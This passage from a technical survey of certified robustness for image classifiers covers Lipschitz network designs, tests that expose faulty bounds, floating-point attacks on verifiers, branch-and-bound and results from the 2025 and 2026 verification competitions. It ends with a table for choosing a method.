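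Extra training data matters more than the type of layer. Generated images raise BRONet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 7.7 points at radius 36/255. When Lai and colleagues changed only the convolutional layers, keeping the loss and generated images the same, seven layer types scored between 76.4% and 78.3%. LiResNet's ordinary regularised convolutions reached 78.1%, and SLL reached 76.8%. In an earlier test by Hu, Zou and colleagues, SLL layers in a LiResNet architecture reached 59.5%, compared with 66.9% for LiResNet's own layers, so the measured gap between layer types also depends on the training method.

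On ImageNet without generated images, BRONet gains 2.3 points over LiResNet at 36/255. The new loss accounts for 1.3 of these points, and a different pooling layer and the orthogonal convolutions add 0.5 each.

LipNeXt, a 2026 design with one to two billion parameters, improves on earlier Lipschitz networks by up to 8% at a radius of 1 on ImageNet. It replaces all convolutions with orthogonal matrices that mix channels and shifts that move some channels one position up, down, left or right. The *LipNeXt* paper justifies this with a theorem about single-channel convolutions with circular padding, stride 1 and a kernel that is small relative to the image. Such a convolution preserves all distances only if its kernel has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. A convolution with that kernel can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign.

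### Expressive power and clean accuracy

The main objection to these designs, as that theorem suggests, is that a tight bound restricts what the network can compute. A LiResNet block has no activation on its residual path, a convex potential layer must use the same weights twice, and a single BRONet reflection can't represent a 90-degree rotation.

Hu, Zou and colleagues reply that depth makes up for simple blocks. Conventional residual networks also give up some freedom by dividing their layers into short blocks, but they benefit because this lets them be much deeper. LiResNet improves with depth while the other two architectures don't, although going from 6 to 18 blocks adds only 1.1 points on CIFAR-10. LipNeXt is stronger evidence because its results keep improving up to billions of parameters.

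Dividing all the scores by 100 divides the Lipschitz constant by 100 and leaves every prediction unchanged, so a small constant doesn't by itself rule out any decision boundary. Brau and colleagues describe the ideal score for two classes as the signed distance from the boundary. This score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and its certified radius is the exact distance to the nearest misclassified input. The difficulty is approximating this score with layers that each have constant 1.

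Lai and colleagues use a standard complexity bound, proportional to the Lipschitz constant L divided by the desired margin, to argue that a Lipschitz network can't achieve a large margin on every image of a large dataset. The bound depends only on this ratio, so the limit comes from requiring a large certified radius and would apply to any architecture. Their loss therefore stops rewarding increases in an image's margin once that margin is large.

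Even with generated training data, BRONet correctly classifies only 52.3% of unaltered ImageNet images, compared with 76.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50. It is unclear how much of this gap in clean accuracy is unavoidable. Hu, Zou and colleagues cite evidence that perfect robust accuracy is possible in principle on many standard datasets, and other work showing that robust classifiers need far more parameters. But they note that some ImageNet images have wrong labels or show several objects, which makes it hard to certify a single class.

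Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, certifies more ImageNet images than LiResNet at the same radius. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) argues that nobody has shown that this gap is a fundamental limit of deterministic certification. Smoothing also gives only probabilistic guarantees. At a false-certificate rate of 0.1%, it needs about 100,000 extra network evaluations per image, whereas LiResNet can certify all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in less than a minute.

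## Checking a bound and choosing a method

A program can return a number that looks like a certified bound but is too optimistic, for example because power iteration stopped early or the code assumed the wrong padding. The tests below, quickest first, can expose such errors.

### Comparing the bound with an attack

A certified lower bound on the margin is wrong if an attack finds an input with a smaller margin, provided the attack and the certificate use the same perturbation ball and preprocessing. A Lipschitz bound can be checked by computing the network's Jacobian at sampled points. Wherever the network is differentiable, the spectral norm of the Jacobian is at most the true Lipschitz constant, so if the norm at any sampled point exceeds the bound, the bound is wrong.

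The gap between a lower bound on the margin and the smallest margin found by an attack gives only an upper limit on how loose the bound is. Suppose the true smallest margin is 0.4, the bound is 0.3 and the best attack reaches 0.6. The gap is 0.3, of which 0.1 comes from the loose bound and 0.2 from the weak attack.

Checking hidden neurons is a sharper test. The user draws a few thousand inputs from the ball, including some of its corners, and checks that every pre-activation stays within its computed range [l, u]. The error starts in the first layer with a violation. ACT, an entrant in the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, has a built-in check of this kind. Evaluating the linear bounds themselves at each sampled input also helps, because a loose final bound can hold even when a coefficient is wrong.

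A single run with ε set to 0 reveals errors such as a wrong bias or wrong preprocessing. Every range shrinks to a point, so the upper and lower bounds must both equal the network's output, apart from rounding. At a larger ε, the looseness of the bound might hide these errors.

A verifier can pass all these tests and still be unsound, because attacks and random samples can miss counterexamples. The competition benchmark SoundnessBench therefore contains counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50 of that year's SoundnessBench instances, including 18 that CORA had reported as proved and 12 that NeuralSAT had reported as proved. Another public benchmark, SAT ReLU, encodes 50 logical formulas that have a solution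 and 50 that have none, so the correct answer is known for every instance.

### Rebuilding a small layer as a dense matrix

For a layer that maps a 6×5 image with two channels to a 6×5 image with three, the dense matrix has only 60 columns and 90 rows. To build it, the user switches off the bias and feeds in 60 images, each with a 1 in a different entry and zeros elsewhere. Each output is one column of the matrix. The structured code should then agree with the matrix on the layer's outputs, its spectral norm and the coefficients after a step of backsubstitution. If the code computes an upper bound on the spectral norm, the bound should be at least as large as the matrix's norm.

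The test image shouldn't be square, and the kernel shouldn't be symmetric. A program that reads the kernel backwards still gives the right result for (1, 2, 1), but not for (1, 2, −1). Comparing norms alone would miss this error, because reversing the kernel doesn't change the norm of a layer with symmetric padding.

Full-size layers are too large for a dense matrix, but one identity still applies. For random x and y,

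y·(Wx) = x·(Wᵀy).

The program computes Wx with its convolution and Wᵀy with the transposed convolution that it uses for backsubstitution. If yᵀ(Wx) and (Wᵀy)ᵀx differ by more than rounding error, the two operations are not transposes of each other.

### Padding, stride, normalisation and branches

Most image classifiers first subtract a mean from each pixel and divide by a standard deviation. The perturbation radius must be divided by the same standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a radius of 8/255 in pixel values becomes 32/255 after normalisation. A program that applies 8/255 to the normalised image certifies a radius of only 2/255 in pixel values.

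Normalisation also affects padding. Padding the normalised image with zeros is equivalent to padding the raw image with the mean colour. If a verifier folds the normalisation into the first convolution and then pads the raw image with zeros, it pads with black instead, so it computes the bounds near the border for a different network.

Converting a strided convolution between frameworks can shift the whole layer by one pixel. With a 3-wide kernel and stride 2 on an input 32 pixels wide, a typical PyTorch layer pads both sides, so its first window starts one pixel before the image. TensorFlow's "same" padding adds one pixel at the far end only, so every window starts one pixel later than in PyTorch. Comparing the outputs of the converted and original networks on a few images reveals the shift.

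Batch normalisation has to be in evaluation mode. A quick test is to keep one image fixed and change the others in its batch, which should leave that image's bound the same.

For residual blocks, a block that always returns zero makes a good test. The first convolution copies x and adds a constant c that is large enough to keep every ReLU active. The second multiplies by −1 and adds c, so that

y = x − (x + c) + c = 0.

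Backsubstitution should return zero for both bounds, apart from rounding. If the program misaligns the two paths by one pixel, it bounds the difference between neighbouring pixels instead, and the bounds are no longer zero.

### When rounding breaks a certificate

The proofs behind these methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round after almost every operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 then leaves 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. The result therefore depends on the order of operations, which may differ between a verifier and a deployed network.

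Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this to attack MIPVerify, a verifier designed to settle every question exactly if it has enough time. Their attack has three steps:

1. Darken an image until MIPVerify only just certifies it, so that changing the brightness factor by less than 10⁻⁷ would reverse the verdict.
2. Use MIPVerify to find an image in the ball with almost the smallest margin.
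3. Add random changes of at most 2·10⁻⁷ to patches of that image until rounding tips the network's answer.

The result is an image that the network misclassifies, inside a ball that MIPVerify has certified. Convolutions make the problem worse because software can compute them in several ways. Jia and Rinard tested five PyTorch implementations and found that they round differently, so an attack has to target each one separately. The Winograd algorithm, which uses fewer multiplications, has larger errors than the others.

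An attacker who can also choose the network has an easier task. Jia and Rinard constructed networks for which CROWN gives wrong results, and Zombori and colleagues (2021) showed that such attacks work on verifiers that ignore rounding.

Even a verifier with perfect arithmetic may analyse the wrong network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that verifiers bound an idealised full-precision network when they should bound the deployed one. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) says that common exchange formats for networks leave out number types and numerical optimisations.

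GPUPoly handles rounding by replacing each coefficient with a small interval. It rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the exact value stays inside. It also widens every term of a sum by one representable number, to cover the different orders in which the network might add the terms. Müller and colleagues report that this doubles the memory and more than doubles the number of operations. This method also rules out standard matrix libraries, so they wrote their own multiplication code.

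Among current tools, PyRAT offers floating-point soundness on a CPU. Its developers don't extend this claim to GPUs, and they chose a GPU machine for the 2026 competition. α,β-CROWN can run in 64-bit arithmetic, which greatly reduces rounding errors but doesn't bound them.

Lipschitz certificates have the same weakness, which is the subject of *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026). A simple correction is possible if rounding can provably shift a computed margin by at most δ anywhere in the ball. The computed margin m at the centre could be too high by δ, and the one at the perturbed image too low by δ, so a certificate at distance r needs

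m − √2·L·r > 2δ.

For a network that nobody has tampered with, a margin bound of 0.3 is very unlikely to fail because of rounding, while a bound of 10⁻⁷ gives little assurance. However, Jia and Rinard warn that ad hoc safety margins don't protect against an attacker. They recommend modelling the arithmetic properly or using quantised networks, which avoid floating-point numbers.

### Testing whether structure tightened the bound

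The only reliable way to attribute a gain is to change one thing at a time.

| Question | Keep the same | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Is the compact storage correct? | Network, slopes, intermediate bounds | Patches or matrix mode (the bounds should agree) |
| Does tracking both paths of a residual block help? | Network, rule for choosing slopes | Add coefficients or add intervals where the paths meet |
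| Does a joint relaxation help? | Network, intermediate bounds | The relaxation of one layer |
| Does faster code help the search? | Network, branching rule, time limit | The code that computes the bound |
| Does an architecture help? | Verifier, training method, data, network size | The architecture |

When a method relies on intermediate bounds, comparing two versions of it takes two runs. In the first, both versions use the same fixed intermediate bounds, so any difference comes from the last backward pass. In the second, each version computes its own intermediate bounds, which shows how a gain in an early layer affects later ones. The difference in the second run can be much larger than in the first.

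When the architecture changes, certified accuracy alone doesn't show whether the bound is tighter, because the new network may itself be more robust, or less accurate on unaltered images. Also reporting accuracy under attack and clean accuracy helps separate these effects from a tighter bound.

### What published comparisons mix together

**Training.** Certified accuracy can drop simply because the verifier doesn't match the training method, as Maleki and Adibi warn in *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026).

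GPUPoly's speed-ups over DeepPoly come partly from faster hardware. The comparison with CROWN-IBP is biased against GPUPoly, because only GPUPoly does the extra computation needed for floating-point soundness.

A verified share measured on few images is imprecise. If the true share is 50%, the standard error is 16 percentage points with 10 images, 5 points with 100, and half a point with 10,000. Several of the average radii in earlier sections come from ten images. When comparing two methods, it helps to run both on the same images, especially if the paper reports how many images only one of them verified.

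**Baselines.** A slow or failing implementation can make a good method look bad. In one MNIST test by Maleki and Adibi, a linear method certified 14% of images and a semidefinite program certified 22%. Running the linear method first and the semidefinite program only on the remaining images certified 36%, the sum of the two, so the methods must have certified almost entirely different images. The semidefinite program is tighter and should also have certified the images that the linear method did. Maleki and Adibi explain that its solver often failed to converge, so the 22% reflects the solver as well as the relaxation.

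The combination also cut the running time from 156 to 72 minutes, so it makes sense to try the faster verifier first. One certificate per image is enough, but if any verifier in the sequence is unsound, the combined result contains its errors.

### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

The yearly competition avoids some of these problems by testing every tool on the same networks, with the same time limits and on similarly priced machines. The table shows results from 2026 for convolutional and residual networks. Each pair gives the number of proofs, then the number of counterexamples. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and never branches.

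| Benchmark | Network | Instances | Time per instance | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | residual, 2.5–3.8 million parameters | 200 | 100 s | 127 + 33 | 125 + 33 | 104 + 33 | 88 + 31 | 0 + 33 |
| TinyImageNet | residual, 3.6 million parameters | 200 | 100 s | 139 + 38 | 139 + 39 | 100 + 36 | 75 + 35 | 0 + 35 |
| Certified training | convolutional (CNN-7) | 60 | 360 s on average | 27 + 11 | 22 + 11 | 16 + 4 | 6 + 10 | 0 + 11 |
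| VGG-16 | convolutional, 138 million parameters | 18 | 1,200 s on average | 18 + 0 | 16 + 0 | 15 + 0 | 15 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| YOLO | small residual object detector | 72 | 300 s on average | 66 + 0 | 64 + 0 | 64 + 0 | 50 + 0 | 8 + 0 |

α,β-CROWN left 40 of the CIFAR-100 instances and 23 of the TinyImageNet instances undecided. It solved every VGG-16 instance, but there were only 18, and some of them changed as little as one pixel. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. The seven-layer networks with certified training were harder, partly by design: 18 of those 60 instances were ones that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve within 1,000 seconds.

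α,β-CROWN solved 129 of 200 CIFAR-100 instances in 2025 and 160 in 2026, but the instances differed, so the increase doesn't measure progress. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet results are also a poor guide to performance on typical images, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed both benchmarks, had removed the images that plain CROWN could verify.

A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gains 10 for a right one. In 2026 α,β-CROWN received one penalty, on SoundnessBench, and NeuralSAT received 94, of which 86 were on dense networks that classify sentences. Tools can be penalized for missing or invalid counterexamples as well as for false proofs. Agate's 955 penalties, for example, came partly from a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote with an AI coding tool in two months, came second overall without a penalty.

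The treatment of rounding can change a verifier's ranking, as it did in the 2025 competition. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could break a property on one machine but not on another, so they scored the competition twice. NNV reported 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances as proved, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so the two must have contradicted each other on at least 19 instances. With no tolerance for counterexamples, NNV received no penalties and came first on this benchmark, but with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ it received 19 penalties and scored zero. NNV's probabilistic mode may explain the false proofs.

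Since 2026, a counterexample must satisfy the input limits exactly. If its output misses the required condition by no more than 10⁻⁴, it still earns points but can't count as evidence against another tool's proof.

### What a tighter first bound is worth

SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN both start from these linear bounds, but SuperSimple proved no CIFAR-100 instances and α,β-CROWN proved 127. Most of the difference comes from branch-and-bound, although α,β-CROWN also adds cutting planes. On a malware benchmark where one pass is usually enough, SuperSimple proved 120 instances and α,β-CROWN proved 121.

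Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, set out the general procedure. For a robustness proof it works like this:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball. If it is positive, the proof is complete.
2. Otherwise, split the problem in two, either by cutting the input region or by fixing one ReLU as active in one part and inactive in the other.
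3. Bound each part. Drop it if its bound is positive, and stop if some actual input in it has a negative margin.
4. Keep splitting the remaining parts until none is left or time runs out.

Their running example has inputs x₁ and x₂ in [−2, 2] and output

y = −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂).

The task is to prove y > −5. Interval bound propagation gives y ≥ −8. Splitting the range of x₁ at zero improves this to −6 in both halves, and splitting x₂ as well gives −4 in all four quarters, so the proof takes seven bounds (1 + 2 + 4). Backsubstitution gives y ≥ −4 without splitting, because the terms in x₁ + x₂ cancel, so it needs only one bound.

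Improving a margin bound from −5 to −0.1 certifies no additional images without branching, but it can considerably shorten a search that branches. If every part needs d splits in succession, the search computes 2^(d+1) − 1 bounds, so saving k levels divides the work by about 2^k. A bound that takes ten times as long to compute therefore shortens the search if it saves four levels (a factor of 16), but not if it saves three (a factor of 8). Tighter intermediate bounds also leave fewer unstable ReLUs to split.

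Real searches are less regular than this, and the best bound before splitting isn't always the best afterward, as the reversal between MaxLin and Ti-Lin suggests. The most useful measure for a user who plans to branch is therefore the number of instances solved within a fixed time. Bunel and colleagues point out that difficulty depends on ε as well as network size, so the comparison should cover several values of ε.

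### Choosing a method

The table lists suggested starting points. "Local" means a bound for one input and its perturbation ball, and "global" means a Lipschitz bound for all inputs.

| Bound | Norm or attack | Network and size | Can the network change? | Method to try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | ℓ∞ | Convolutional or residual, up to a few million parameters | No | α,β-CROWN in patches mode, with branching |
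| Local | ℓ∞ | Convolutional, millions of neurons | No | One DeepPoly pass with precomputed windows (Scepter), then input splitting if few inputs vary |
| Local | ℓ∞, with floating-point soundness | Convolutional or residual, up to about a million neurons | No | GPUPoly, or PyRAT on a CPU for smaller networks |
| Local | ℓ∞ | With max pooling | No | MaxLin's pooling bound for a single pass, Ti-Lin's when splitting ReLUs |
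| Local | ℓ∞ | Any size that certified training can handle | Yes | Certified training without max pooling, then CROWN-IBP, then α,β-CROWN for undecided images |
| Local | ℓ2 | Small or medium convolutional | No | SDP-CROWN, or the method of Chiu and colleagues if memory allows |
| Local, for very many images | ℓ2 | Up to ImageNet scale | Yes | LiResNet or BRONet, with guaranteed upper bounds on the layer norms |
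| Local | One patch, any change | Image classifier | Yes | BagCert, or masking of the input image if many runs per image are affordable |
| Local | A few known pixels | Convolutional, up to VGG size | No | ImageStars |
| Global | ℓ2 | Small dense | No | LipSDP with one multiplier per neuron |
| Global | ℓ2 | Small or medium convolutional or residual | No | GLipSDP |
| Global | ℓ2 | Large convolutional or residual | No | Gram iteration for the layer norms, then LipLT or the split-ReLU bound for residual blocks |
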